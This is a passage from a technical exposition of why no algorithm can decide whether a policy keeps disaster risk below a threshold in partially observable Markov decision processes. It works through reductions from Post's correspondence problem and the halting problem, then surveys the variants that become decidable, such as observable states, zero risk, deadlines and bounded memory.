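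*Checking a whole record.* The automaton makes such a comparison for every change in either counter, adjusting where the counter should have gone up or down by 1. It marks the record "correct" if every comparison gives "same" and "incorrect" if every comparison gives "different". Otherwise, it ignores the record and goes on to the next copy. The two marks are equally likely for a genuine record, but if the record contains even one counter error, "incorrect" is at least 2,048 times as likely as "correct".

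The automaton accepts as soon as it marks a record "correct". It rejects if, before that, it marks ten records "incorrect", a record fails one of the simple checks, or the input ends.

If the counter machine halts, we can build an input that repeats the genuine record many times. The probability of ten "incorrect" marks before the first "correct" one is 1/2¹⁰, which is less than 0.001. With enough copies, the probability that the input ends before a decision is as small as we like. The automaton therefore accepts a long enough input of this kind with probability above 0.99.

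If the counter machine never halts, there is no genuine record of it halting, so every record in every input contains an error. Each mark is then "incorrect" with probability at least 2,048/2,049, and the probability that a "correct" mark comes before the tenth "incorrect" one is below 0.005. The automaton accepts each input with probability below 0.01.

An algorithm that could decide which kind of automaton we have would therefore also decide whether the counter machine halts. To get a smaller ε, we can require more than ten "incorrect" marks and replace 12 with a larger number.

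The words can be extremely long. Rote estimates that a run of m steps requires about 5 × 4^(m²) copies of the record, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for a run of ten steps. But the theorem only concerns whether a suitable word exists, however long it is.

A similar gap follows from the emptiness theorem. In a construction that Gimbert and Oualhadj devised and Fijalkow simplified, a new automaton runs the old one n times in a row. It accepts if all n runs accept, rejects if all n reject, and otherwise starts another round. Suppose the old automaton accepts some word with probability 0.51. Repeating this word 100 times per round makes the odds of acceptance against rejection (0.51/0.49)¹⁰⁰, or about 55 to 1, and 200 repetitions make them about 3,000 to 1. Given enough rounds, the new automaton almost certainly reaches a decision, so with enough repetitions per round, its chance of acceptance can come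 as close to 1 as we like.

If the old automaton accepts every word with probability at most 1/2, acceptance is no more likely than rejection in any round, so the new automaton also accepts every word with probability at most 1/2. Therefore, no algorithm can distinguish automata whose acceptance probabilities come arbitrarily close to 1 from those whose acceptance probabilities never exceed 1/2.

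These gaps rule out approximate answers as well as exact ones. An algorithm that could estimate the least upper bound of an automaton's acceptance probabilities to within 0.4 could also distinguish a value of at least 0.99 from one of at most 0.01.

### From words to plans

Condon later worked with Omid Madani and Steve Hanks on planning, where an agent looks for a course of action that reaches a goal with high enough probability. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis had shown in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that with hidden states and a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Such problems may take impractically long to solve, but they are decidable.

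Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis left the infinite-horizon case open. In *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) present their theorem as the answer to that question.

To turn an automaton into a planning problem, we keep its states and treat its letters as actions. Each action changes the state with the same probabilities as the corresponding letter. The agent receives no informative signals, so a plan is a finite sequence of actions and corresponds to a word. The accepting states become the goal states, and a plan succeeds if it ends in one of them. Its probability of success is therefore the acceptance probability of the word, so some plan succeeds with probability above 1/2 exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above 1/2.

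In a POMDP, the agent acts forever and succeeds if it ever reaches the goal, so passing through an accepting state halfway through a word must not count. To ensure this, we add a "stop" action and two absorbing states, a goal and a failure state, which can be entered only by stopping. Stopping moves the system to the goal from an accepting state and to failure from any other state. An agent that follows a word and then stops reaches the goal with exactly the word's acceptance probability, and one that never stops never reaches it.

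Choosing a plan at random doesn't help, because the probability of success is then an average over the plans' probabilities, and that average can exceed 1/2 only if at least one plan's probability does. So the policy-existence problem for reaching a goal is undecidable for blind policies. It is also undecidable for POMDPs in general, because an algorithm for all POMDPs would have to work for those without informative signals.

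The stronger results also apply to planning. By the gap theorem, no algorithm can distinguish planning problems in which some plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99 from those in which every plan succeeds with probability at most 0.01. Adding "stop" and the two new states to Rote's seven-state automaton gives a single nine-state system for which plan existence is undecidable when only the initial belief varies.

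An agent whose only goal is to avoid the failure state could do so by never stopping, so the proof for state avoidance has to rule out that option.

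## Why can no algorithm decide whether some policy keeps the risk below the threshold?

According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani and colleagues proved that the policy-existence problem for state avoidance is undecidable, both for agents that receive partial information and for agents that observe nothing.

The results of Madani and colleagues (2003) cover problems in which an agent acts over an infinite or indefinite horizon with only probabilistic information about the state. They also extend the results to approximation problems with undiscounted objectives. That extension can't include avoidance, because Bertrand and colleagues have an algorithm that approximates p*.

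Later authors often cite the 2003 paper for a result about a different problem. For example, *Computing the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the result that no algorithm can compute the maximum probability of reaching a target.

### The agent that never stops

The proof starts with the planning problem built from the emptiness proof's automaton and the "stop" action. It treats the goal as a safe state and the failure state as the bad state. If an agent follows a word and then stops, the probability of disaster is 1 minus the word's acceptance probability.

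For the pairs A = (1, 12) and B = (21, 1), the word AB solves the puzzle. An agent that plays A, B and then "stop" has a disaster probability just below 1/2. If it plays only A and then "stop", the probability is 0.5017. So far, the risk is below 1/2 only when the agent plays a solution.

But an agent can also play A forever, so that it never stops and never enters the bad state. The minimum disaster probability p* is therefore 0 for every list of pairs. At any threshold above 0, the answer is yes whether or not the puzzle has a solution, so an algorithm that answers the question can't be used to decide the puzzle.

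A deadline would force the agent to stop, but the proof would no longer work. No algorithm can compute, from a list of pairs, a limit on the length of the list's shortest solution, so with any fixed deadline the agent might run out of time before it completed the only solution. A fixed deadline would also mean that a finite calculation could answer the question.

Another idea is to make every letter lead to disaster with some probability, say 0.1. An agent that never stops is then certain to meet disaster, but longer words also become riskier. After n letters and a stop, the probability of safety is 0.9ⁿ times the acceptance probability. If the automaton accepts a one-letter word with probability 0.45, an agent that plays it is safe with probability 0.405. If the automaton accepts a three-letter word with probability 0.54, an agent that plays it is safe with probability only 0.394. The shorter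 word is safer, even though the automaton accepts only the longer one with probability above 1/2. Since a solution can have any length, no single threshold separates the lists that have solutions from those that don't.

### A lottery that favours neither outcome

The distortion disappears if the process can also end well. We fix a rational number c between 0 and 1, such as 0.1. At each letter, the process ends with probability c, and permanent safety and disaster are equally likely endings. Otherwise, the automaton moves as before. To build this in, we multiply every entry in the automaton's transition tables by 1 − c and add a probability of c/2 for the safe state and c/2 for the bad state. The "stop" action works as before, without this random ending.

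Suppose the automaton accepts a word of n letters with probability p. An agent that plays this word and then stops is safe with probability

(1 − (1 − c)ⁿ)/2 + (1 − c)ⁿ · p.

The first term covers the runs that the lottery ends before the agent stops, half of which end safely. The second covers the runs that survive until then. Subtracting the sum from 1 gives the disaster probability

D = 1/2 − (1 − c)ⁿ · (p − 1/2).

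The factor (1 − c)ⁿ shrinks as the word gets longer but stays positive. So D is below 1/2 if p is above 1/2, equal to 1/2 if p is 1/2, and above 1/2 if p is below 1/2. For example, with c = 0.1 and n = 3, the factor is 0.729, so an acceptance probability of 0.6 gives a risk of 0.4271, and one of 0.4 gives a risk of 0.5729.

If the agent never stops, the lottery eventually ends the process. With c = 0.1, the probability that the process is still running is about 0.00003 after 100 letters, and it tends to zero as the agent plays more. The coin then makes the probability of disaster exactly 1/2, rather than 0, whichever letters the agent plays.

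The table applies this to the pairs A and B, again with c = 0.1.

| Policy | Probability that the automaton accepts the word | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 0 | 1 |
| A, stop | 0.4983 | 0.5015 |
| B, stop | 0.4880 | 0.5108 |
| B, A, stop | 0.4931 | 0.5056 |
| A, B, stop | 0.50000095 | 0.49999923 |
| Never stop | – | 0.5 |

Only solutions bring the risk below 1/2. AB does so by a larger margin than longer solutions such as ABAB, because both the bonus from the emptiness proof and the factor (1 − c)ⁿ shrink with length, so p* is about 0.49999923 for this list. For a list without a solution, such as the single pair (1, 11), every word leads to a risk above 1/2 and the best policy is never to stop, so p* = 1/2.

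We can mechanically turn any list of pairs into an avoidance problem by building the automaton for the list, adding "stop" and the lottery, and setting the threshold at 1/2. Some policy then keeps the probability of disaster below the threshold exactly when the list has a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether such a policy exists would therefore also decide whether the list has a solution. This is Post's problem, which is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists.

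The same method works for an automaton with an acceptance threshold λ other than 1/2. The coin must then lead to the safe state with probability λ, and the probability of safety becomes λ + (1 − c)ⁿ · (p − λ). The lottery adds no states beyond the safe and bad states that stopping already requires. Applying the method to Rote's seven-state automaton therefore gives a single nine-state avoidance system for which the question is undecidable, even though only the initial belief varies between inputs.

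### Random policies and informative signals

So far, each policy has been a fixed sequence of actions. Choosing actions at random doesn't help a blind agent avoid disaster, just as it doesn't help one reach a goal. A random policy's probability of disaster is an average of the risks of fixed sequences, so it can be below 1/2 only if some fixed sequence has a risk below 1/2.

The argument still holds if the agent learns at once that the process has ended, because no later action can change the outcome. While the process continues, the agent receives the same signal at every step, so its plan for those steps is still one sequence of letters, possibly followed by "stop".

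The agent must not see the automaton's state. If it could, it could stop as soon as it reached an accepting state and choose different letters in different states. Its success would then no longer depend on the acceptance probability of a single word, and the link to Post's problem would be lost.

As in the proof about goals, undecidability for blind agents implies undecidability for POMDPs in general. This does not establish undecidability for a narrower class in which every system gives the agent good information, because that class may leave out the blind systems the proof depends on.

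### The proof by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol

*Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*, a technical report by Chatterjee (2009), gives a detailed proof for avoidance. The proof appears again in a longer paper by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Tracol (2011), *The Decidability Frontier for Probabilistic Automata on Infinite Words*. In both, an automaton reads an infinite word, and a run is safe if it never leaves a given set of states. An infinite word is a blind policy without randomness, so a word that is safe with probability above λ is a blind policy with a disaster probability below 1 − λ.

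Their construction starts directly from Post's problem. It again represents each joined string by a fraction, but the last digit now counts most. In base 4, the string 121 becomes 1/4 + 2/16 + 1/64, or 0.3906, and 12 becomes 2/4 + 1/16, or 0.5625. This order makes the fraction easy to update. If the string so far has the fraction x, and we add a string of length k with the fraction s, the new fraction is

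s + x/4ᵏ.

An automaton with two working states, "high" and "low", can carry out this update. It moves from low to high with probability s and stays in high with probability s + 1/4ᵏ. If it was in high with probability x before the update, it is in high with probability s + x/4ᵏ afterward, as required. For example, adding 21 to the string 1 changes the probability from 0.25 to 0.375 + 0.25/16 = 0.3906, which is the fraction for 121.

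Chatterjee and colleagues also make each letter lead to disaster with probability 1/2, before any such move can happen. Stopping leads to safety from high and to disaster from low. After n letters and a stop, the automaton for the first strings is safe with probability x/2ⁿ, and a similar automaton for the second strings is safe with probability y/2ⁿ. Without a stop, both are certain to end in disaster.

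Dangerous letters penalise long words. Chatterjee and colleagues cancel the penalty by combining each automaton with the opposite of the other. The opposite of an automaton has its safe and bad endings swapped. This swap is valid only because every letter ends the run with probability at least 1/2. The run therefore has probability zero of going on forever, so the probabilities of the two endings add up to 1.

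Let d be the difference (x − y)/2ⁿ. A fair coin that chooses between the first automaton and the opposite of the second gives a probability of safety of (1 + d)/2. The reverse combination gives (1 − d)/2. If we run both combinations side by side and require both to end safely, the probability is

(1 + d)/2 × (1 − d)/2 = (1 − d²)/4.

The probability of safety is 1/4 if the strings match and lower if they don't. For the word A, x is 0.25 and y is 0.5625, so d is about −0.156 and the probability is 0.2439. For AB, it is 0.25.

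As in the emptiness proof, a small bonus that shrinks with the length of the word raises the matches above the threshold and leaves the mismatches below it. The final automaton runs either the pair of combinations or the bonus device, each with probability 1/2. Some word is safe with probability above 1/8, and so leads to disaster with probability below 7/8, exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An agent that never stops has d = 0 and receives no bonus, so its probability of safety is exactly at the threshold of 1/8. Waiting forever also lands exactly on the threshold in the lottery.

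The printed construction needs three small corrections, none of which affects the theorem. First, an agent that stops before playing any letter would receive the largest bonus, so an immediate stop must lead to disaster. Second, allowing the digit 0 gives different strings, such as 1 and 01, the same fraction, so the digits should start at 1. Third, Chatterjee and colleagues give the product as 1/4 − d² instead of (1 − d²)/4. The true penalty for a mismatch is therefore a quarter of what they state, and using a smaller bonus compensates for this.

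They also extend the result to every rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a fixed chance of safety or disaster at the start. In the lottery system, for a threshold of 0.01, the first step leads to permanent safety with probability 0.98 and starts the original process with probability 0.02. A policy whose risk was D now has a risk of 0.02D, which is below 0.01 exactly when D is below 1/2. For a threshold of 0.9, the first step leads to disaster with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts the original process. The total risk is then 0.8 + 0.2D, which is below 0.9 exactly when D is below 1/2. Lowering the threshold therefore doesn't make the question decidable, as long as the tolerated risk is above zero.

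The same model also describes programs that watch a running system for errors. In *On the Expressiveness and Complexity of Randomization in Finite State Monitors*, Chadha, Sistla and Viswanathan study monitors that read an endless stream of events, change state at random and raise an alarm by entering an absorbing reject state. If we treat the events as actions and the reject state as the disaster, such a monitor is a blind avoidance problem. Some stream keeps the probability of an alarm below a threshold exactly when some blind policy keeps the risk below it.

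### Asking for an exact risk

Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide whether some infinite word has exactly a given probability of safety. In this proof they rule out the agent that never stops in the opposite way, by making its probability of safety higher than the given value.

The construction runs one of three automata, each with probability 1/3: the automaton for the first strings, the opposite of the automaton for the second strings, or a third automaton that stays safe until the agent stops. An agent that never stops is safe with probability 0 in the first case and 1 in the other two, which gives 2/3 overall. An agent that stops after n letters is safe with probability 1/3 + d/3, which is exactly 1/3 if the strings match. If we again rule out stopping immediately, some word has a probability of exactly 1/3 if and only if the puzzle has a solution.

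This proof would fail if policies could be random. For example, the single pair (1, 11) has no solution. Playing it once and then stopping gives a probability of safety below 1/3, because x is smaller than y, while never stopping gives 2/3. An agent that chooses between these two plans with suitable probabilities is safe with probability exactly 1/3. Randomness can produce any value between two others but none better than the best sequence gives, so it affects whether a policy can achieve an exact risk but not whether one can keep the risk below a threshold.

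### When the risk may equal the threshold

Suppose the designer also accepts a disaster probability equal to the threshold. The answer for the lottery system at 1/2 is then always yes, because the agent can choose never to stop. The construction by Chatterjee and colleagues has the same limitation at 7/8. This difficulty doesn't arise for finite words. Bertrand and colleagues list as undecidable the question of whether some finite word avoids a state with at least a given probability. However, a finite word has to end, and an agent in a POMDP acts forever.

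Adjusting the lottery would not help, because no construction can give some policy a risk of at most 1/2 exactly when a list of pairs has a solution. The lowest n-step risk tends to p*, so an algorithm can confirm that p* is above a threshold whenever it is. This makes the "no" cases of the non-strict question semi-decidable. If such a construction existed, we could confirm that a list had no solution by confirming that p* was above 1/2. We can already confirm that a list has a solution by trying sequences until one works. Running both searches in parallel would therefore decide Post's problem, which no algorithm can do.

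The proof has to start from an undecidable question in which "yes" means that something goes on forever, such as whether a computer program never halts. The link is a version of Post's problem in which we ask whether some endless sequence of pairs makes the two joined strings, which are now infinite, identical.

We start with the standard conversion of a program into pairs of strings, but keep only the pairs that extend the program's run and leave out those that let the first string catch up after the program halts. While the program runs, there is always a pair that lets the first string repeat what the second already contains, and these same pairs write the program's next step on the second string. If the program halts, the second string contains a symbol for the halting state. No pair has this symbol in its first string, so the two strings must eventually differ. An infinite match therefore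 exists exactly when the program never halts.

The conversion requires the sequence to begin with a particular start pair, which writes the program's initial situation on the second side. The POMDP can enforce this by processing the start pair whatever the agent's first action is.

A very small program shows how this works. It has only two situations, p and q, and begins in p. The symbol # separates the steps, so the start pair is (#, #p#). If the program alternates between p and q forever, the other pairs are (p, q), (q, p) and (#, #). Playing (p, q), (#, #), (q, p), (#, #) over and over makes both strings equal to

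#p#q#p#q#p#q…

If the program halts on reaching q, there is no pair (q, p). The strings can agree on #p#, but the second then continues with q, which the first cannot match.

*From infinite strings to risk.* Digits stand for the symbols, and each action is a pair. There is no "stop" action. At the start, the system picks one of the three coin tests from the emptiness proof, with the same probabilities as before. The system moves to the safe state where the automaton would accept and to the bad state where it would reject. The first test therefore leads to disaster unless both sides show heads, and each of the other two leads to disaster if both of its devices show heads.

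Each device stays undecided with probability only 1/4 at each digit, so over an infinite string it settles with probability 1. It settles on heads with probability x for the first side and y for the second, where x and y are the base-4 fractions for the two infinite strings, with the first digit again counting most. The disaster probability is therefore

(1 − xy)/2 + x²/4 + y²/4 = 1/2 + (x − y)²/4.

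The risk is never below 1/2, and it equals 1/2 only if x = y. No two of the digits 1, 2 and 3 differ by more than 2, so different infinite strings have different fractions, by the same argument as for finite strings. Some sequence therefore has a risk of at most 1/2 exactly when there is an infinite match, and there is an infinite match exactly when the program never halts. An algorithm for the non-strict question would therefore solve the halting problem.

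In the small example, let #, p and q be the digits 1, 2 and 3. If the program alternates forever, the matching sequence gives x = y = 103/255, or about 0.404, and the risk is exactly 1/2. If the program halts at q, the agent does best by playing (p, q), then (#, #), and then (p, q) forever. The first string is then 1212222…, which gives a fraction of about 0.4010, and the second is 12131333…, which gives about 0.4043. The risk p* is about 0.5000026, less than three in a million above the threshold, even though the program halts after a single step.

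Every string in every pair must contain at least one symbol. If a pair added nothing to the first side, the agent could play it forever and leave the first side's devices undecided. An undecided device never causes disaster in the test that requires two heads, so the agent would have another way to stay safe by never finishing. The conversion described here meets this condition because every pair adds at least one symbol to each side.

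The problem remains undecidable when random policies are allowed. Every sequence has a risk of at least 1/2, so a random policy can average 1/2 only if it selects, with probability 1, sequences whose risk is exactly 1/2, which means at least one such sequence exists. As before, the result extends from blind agents to POMDPs in general, and adding an initial chance of safety or disaster extends it to every other rational threshold strictly between 0 and 1.

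No policy in this system ever has a risk below 1/2, so the answer to the strict question is always no. The lottery system shows that no algorithm can decide the strict version, and the coin tests show the same for the non-strict version. In both systems, the hard part is determining whether p* is exactly 1/2 or differs from it by a tiny amount.

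## Which changes to the question make it decidable?

The undecidability proofs assume a hidden state, a threshold strictly between 0 and 1, unlimited time and no limit on the agent's memory. If we drop any one of these assumptions, an algorithm can answer the question, though it often needs a great deal of computation. Giving the agent better signals makes the question decidable only in some cases.

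### If the agent sees the state

For example, a machine may be in one of three states: worn, retired or burst. Burst is the bad state, and a retired machine stays retired. An operator who sees that the machine is worn can keep it running or shut it down. If the operator keeps it running, it bursts with probability 0.03, retires with probability 0.07 and otherwise stays worn. If the operator shuts it down, it bursts with probability 0.25 and otherwise retires.

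Let x(q) be the minimum disaster probability from state q. The linear program is to maximise x(worn) + x(retired) + x(burst) subject to

x(burst) = 1,

x(retired) = 0,

x(worn) ≤ 0.03 · x(burst) + 0.07 · x(retired) + 0.9 · x(worn),

x(worn) ≤ 0.25 · x(burst) + 0.75 · x(retired).

Each action has one inequality, which holds because the minimum risk can't exceed the risk of taking that action first and acting as well as possible afterwards. The minimum risk is the largest number that satisfies all the inequalities, so the program maximises even though the operator wants a low risk. The first inequality gives x(worn) ≤ 0.3 and the second gives x(worn) ≤ 0.25, so p* = 0.25. The operator should shut the machine down at once, although keeping it running carries a risk of only 3% per step.

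The line x(retired) = 0 is necessary because without it, the only constraint on a retired machine would be x(retired) ≤ x(retired). That allows any value, so the program would wrongly give disaster a probability of 1. An algorithm therefore first finds every state from which the agent can stay safe for ever and sets each one's variable to 0.

For n states and m actions, the program has n variables and at most nm inequalities, so a computer can solve it in polynomial time. Comparing p* with τ then settles both the strict and the non-strict question. The solution also provides an optimal policy, which takes in each state an action whose inequality holds with equality. This policy is optimal because, in an avoidance problem, it is enough that each action preserves the minimum risk. The agent needs no memory or randomness, and Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State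 Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, recall that the same is true of reaching a goal while avoiding bad states.

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the number of states. Designers often describe a system by yes-or-no features instead, and 40 features give about a trillion states. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (1997), in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, compare the two descriptions for an agent that sees the state and wants to reach a goal. Deciding whether a good enough plan exists is complete for polynomial time if the input lists the states, but complete for exponential time (EXPTIME) if it lists only features. No EXPTIME-complete problem has an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the length of the input, because these are the hardest problems in EXPTIME and some problems in EXPTIME provably have no such algorithm.

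### If the tolerated risk is zero

If the state is hidden again but the probability of disaster must be exactly 0, an algorithm can work with belief supports, of which a system with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1. When the agent takes action a from support b and receives signal s, the new support contains every state q′ for which P(q, a, s, q′) > 0 for some q in b.

The algorithm starts with the family of all supports and shrinks it:

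1. Delete every support that contains a bad state.
2. Delete every support from which each action can lead, after some signal, to a support that is no longer in the family.
3. Repeat step 2 until it deletes nothing.

The answer is yes exactly when the initial support survives. From any surviving support, the agent has an action that leads only to surviving supports, whatever signal arrives, and no surviving support contains a bad state. From a support removed in the k-th round of step 2, disaster occurs with positive probability within k steps, whatever the agent does.

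For example, a robot is in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from west to east, with a drop at each end. At every step it must move one cell east or west. Cell 1 is slippery, so a move east from there sometimes leaves the robot where it is. The robot receives no informative signals. After step 1, seven supports remain.

| Round | Deleted | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} | Going west may mean falling from cell 1, and going east may mean falling from cell 3 |
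| 2 | {1, 2} | West may mean a fall, and east leads to {1, 2, 3} |
| 3 | {1} and {2, 3} | The only move without an immediate risk leads to {1, 2} |
| 4 | None | {2} and {3} lead to each other |

A robot that knows it is in cell 2 can avoid all risk by alternating between east and west forever, but one that starts in cell 1 can't, because it never learns whether it slipped.

If the robot can feel a slip, the algorithm treats the two outcomes of a move separately. Going east from {1} then leads to {1} after a slip and to {2} otherwise. Going east from {1, 2} leads to {1} or {2, 3}, and going west from {2, 3} leads back to {1, 2}. Five supports now remain, and the robot can start safely from cell 1.

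The calculation depends on whether the robot can slip, but not on how likely it is to slip. Disaster has probability 0 exactly when every finite path to a bad state has probability 0. A path's probability is a product, which is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so changing a factor from one half to one in a million doesn't change the answer. The algorithm therefore gives the same answer for a tiny risk as for a large one. For example, if the robot slips one time in a million and can't feel it, it can start in cell 1, go east, and then alternate between east and west. Its disaster probability is then only one in a million, but the answer to the zero-risk question is still no.

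Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020) use this independence from exact probabilities in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* to build a "shield" for an agent that is still learning. The shield blocks every action that might lead out of the family of safe supports, and its designer needs to know only which transitions are possible. Their task is slightly harder than avoiding disaster alone, because the agent must also reach a goal with probability 1. They report that their method handles systems with billions of supports.

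In the worst case the algorithm takes exponential time, because it may have to examine all 2ⁿ − 1 supports. Junges and Seshia's version of the problem, which includes a goal, is EXPTIME-complete. Avoiding disaster is EXPTIME-hard even without a goal. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) use this known result in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives*, where they prove another problem EXPTIME-hard by reducing the zero-risk question to it.

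The zero-risk question is PSPACE-complete for a blind agent, which is probably easier than for an agent that receives observations. Each action leads from a support to exactly one other, so a safe policy is an endless path through the supports. An algorithm can guess such a path one action at a time, storing only the current support and a step counter. A path of 2ⁿ steps must visit some support twice, and the agent can then repeat that loop forever. A systematic search can replace the guesses and still use only polynomial memory, by a theorem of Walter Savitch.

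The blind problem is also PSPACE-hard, because it can encode whether a computer program with a fixed amount of memory ever halts. The agent's actions write out the contents of the program's memory, symbol by symbol, at every step. At the start, the system secretly picks one memory cell to check, and a wrong symbol for that cell leads to disaster. The system only has to store which cell it picked and what that cell and its neighbours contained at the previous step. An agent that tolerates no risk must write every symbol correctly, and it can do so for ever only if the program never halts.

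It is also decidable whether some policy keeps the probability of disaster below 1. Such a policy exists exactly when the system can move, without disaster, from a possible initial state to some state q such that the support {q} survives the deletions. The agent plays the actions along that path and then acts as if it knew that the state was q. With positive probability the state is q, and the agent is then safe forever. If the system can reach no such state, then from every state it can reach, disaster follows within some fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability, so disaster eventually happens with probability 1. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) gives EXPTIME-completeness for a more general problem, in which the agent wants a positive chance of visiting the bad states only finitely often. Avoiding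 disaster is the special case where bad states are absorbing.

### If there is a deadline

With a deadline of H steps, a policy is a finite tree. It names a first action, then a second action for each possible signal, and so on. With two signals and ten steps, a policy covers 1,023 signal histories, so with two actions there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. An algorithm can find the lowest risk without listing them all. It works through the tree of possible actions and signals branch by branch, taking the lowest risk over the actions and adding up the risks over the signals. This may take exponential time, but the algorithm only has to store one branch at a time.

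*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) gives the complexity of maximising expected reward by a deadline, where a deadline of 1,000 steps counts as an input of length 1,000. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the agent sees the state. It is NP-complete for blind agents and, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis had shown, PSPACE-complete for POMDPs in general. NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. For a blind agent, the proof is the sequence of actions it takes up to the deadline.

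The hardness carries over to avoidance. Consider these conditions on two statements x and y:

- x or y is true;
- x is false or y is true;
- x is true or y is false.

The system secretly picks one condition at random. The agent then declares each of x and y true or false, and disaster follows if the declarations violate the secret condition. Declaring both true satisfies all three conditions, so the minimum risk is 0. If we add a fourth condition, "x is false or y is false", every pair of declarations violates exactly one of the four, so the minimum risk is 1/4. With many statements and three in each condition, deciding whether a blind agent can reduce the risk to 0 is the satisfiability problem 3SAT, which is NP-complete.

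The problem moves from NP to PSPACE if every second statement is settled at random and the agent is told the result. A policy with no risk must then have a response to every possible random outcome.

Seeing the state occasionally makes the problem easier only if the agent learns nothing in between. Bovy and Probine's paper also covers systems in which each signal either reveals the state or is blank. For these systems the problem is NP-complete, because the agent only has to remember the last state it saw, when it saw it and the current time. If other signals can arrive in between, the problem is PSPACE-hard again. The proof adds a chance of one half that the agent sees the state at each step. With positive probability the agent still sees nothing useful before the deadline, and an agent that tolerates no risk must be prepared for that case too.

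A deadline keeps the question decidable even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. In *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026) let an adversary choose these probabilities from given sets at every step. They find that comparing total reward up to a deadline with a threshold is decidable and PSPACE-hard, whether the threshold is strict or non-strict. Both versions are undecidable without the deadline.

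### If the agent has limited memory

A policy with k memory states uses its current memory state and the latest signal to choose an action, possibly at random, and then updates its memory state. There are infinitely many such policies, because the probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1, but a finite list of numbers describes each policy.

The simplest example is a lock. A blind agent is safe only if it presses a at the first step and b at the second. With one memory state it must use the same probabilities at both steps. If it presses a with probability p, its disaster probability is

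1 − p(1 − p).

The risk is lowest at p = 1/2, where it equals 3/4, so a threshold of 0.8 is achievable but 0.7 is not. An agent that always presses the same button has a risk of 1, so randomness helps when memory is limited, although it never helps an agent with unlimited memory. With two memory states, the agent can press a, then b, and have no risk.

In general, Junges and Jansen's 2017 paper combines each state of the system with each memory state and treats the policy's probabilities as unknowns. If the agent picks an action with probability p, the system then makes a certain move with probability 0.6 and the agent's memory changes in a certain way with probability r, the combined transition has probability 0.6pr. Write T(i, j) for the resulting polynomial for the move from combined state i to combined state j. The policy-existence problem is then whether there are probabilities for the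 policy, and numbers x(i) ≥ 0, such that

x(i) = 1 for every i that contains a bad state,

x(i) ≥ Σ_j T(i, j) · x(j) for every other i,

x(start) < τ.

The true disaster probabilities are the smallest numbers that satisfy the first two lines, so if any solution has x(start) below τ, the true risk is below τ too. For the non-strict question, we replace < with ≤ in the last line.

This is a finite system of polynomial inequalities in real numbers, and Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide whether any such system has a solution. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2012) cites a later result that the algorithm needs only polynomial memory. If the policy cannot use randomness, the problem is in NP, because one can guess the policy and then find its risk by solving linear equations.

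Random policies seem to be harder. Vlassis and Littman's paper shows that, with discounted costs, it is NP-hard to decide whether an agent that chooses its actions with the same probabilities at every step can meet a target cost. The problem is also at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots, √c₁ + … + √cₙ, is at most a given whole number. Square roots appear because the best probabilities can be irrational. Nobody knows whether the square-root problem is in NP. For reaching a target with a fixed amount of memory, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, list the numerical question as exactly as hard as deciding general systems of polynomial inequalities. For avoidance, NP-hardness follows from the game with secret conditions. If a signal tells the agent which statement to declare next, the agent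 needs no memory, but finding a policy without risk is still as hard as 3SAT.

A memory limit can raise the risk from 0 to 1. The robot that starts in cell 2 of the corridor stays safe forever if it alternates between east and west, which takes two memory states. With only one, it goes east with the same probability at every step and eventually falls off an end, whatever that probability is. In other systems, the memory needed grows exponentially with the number of states, as Junges and Seshia note for the combination of a goal and zero risk. Such cases may be uncommon in practice, since Junges and Jansen found that a small amount of memory was often enough on typical test problems.

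The question has to specify the memory limit. If we ask whether a policy with *some* finite number of memory states keeps the risk below τ, the problem is undecidable again. In the lottery system, every policy that keeps the risk below the threshold by playing a solution and then stopping needs only finite memory, so restricting the agent to finite memory changes none of the answers. The problem is only semi-decidable, by trying memory limits of k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until some policy works.

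### If the signals sometimes reveal the state

The undecidability proofs use POMDPs in which the agent cannot tell which state it is in for as long as it keeps playing. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, study two classes of POMDP that rule this out. In a weakly revealing POMDP, whatever the agent does, it can work out the exact state infinitely often, with probability 1. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state.

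The decidability theorems for these two classes cover only whether the agent can achieve an objective with probability 1. When the objective is simply to avoid disaster, this is the question of whether the risk can be zero, which is decidable in every POMDP. The theorems help with richer objectives, such as avoiding a state from some point onwards. Whether some policy achieves this with probability 1 is undecidable in general but EXPTIME-complete in both classes.

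Questions about numerical thresholds for avoidance remain undecidable in weakly revealing POMDPs, as the lottery system shows. If a signal announces each ending and whether it is safe or disastrous, the system is weakly revealing, because the process ends with probability 1 under every policy and the agent knows the state from then on. But the signal comes too late to help the agent avoid disaster, so adding it doesn't make the question decidable.

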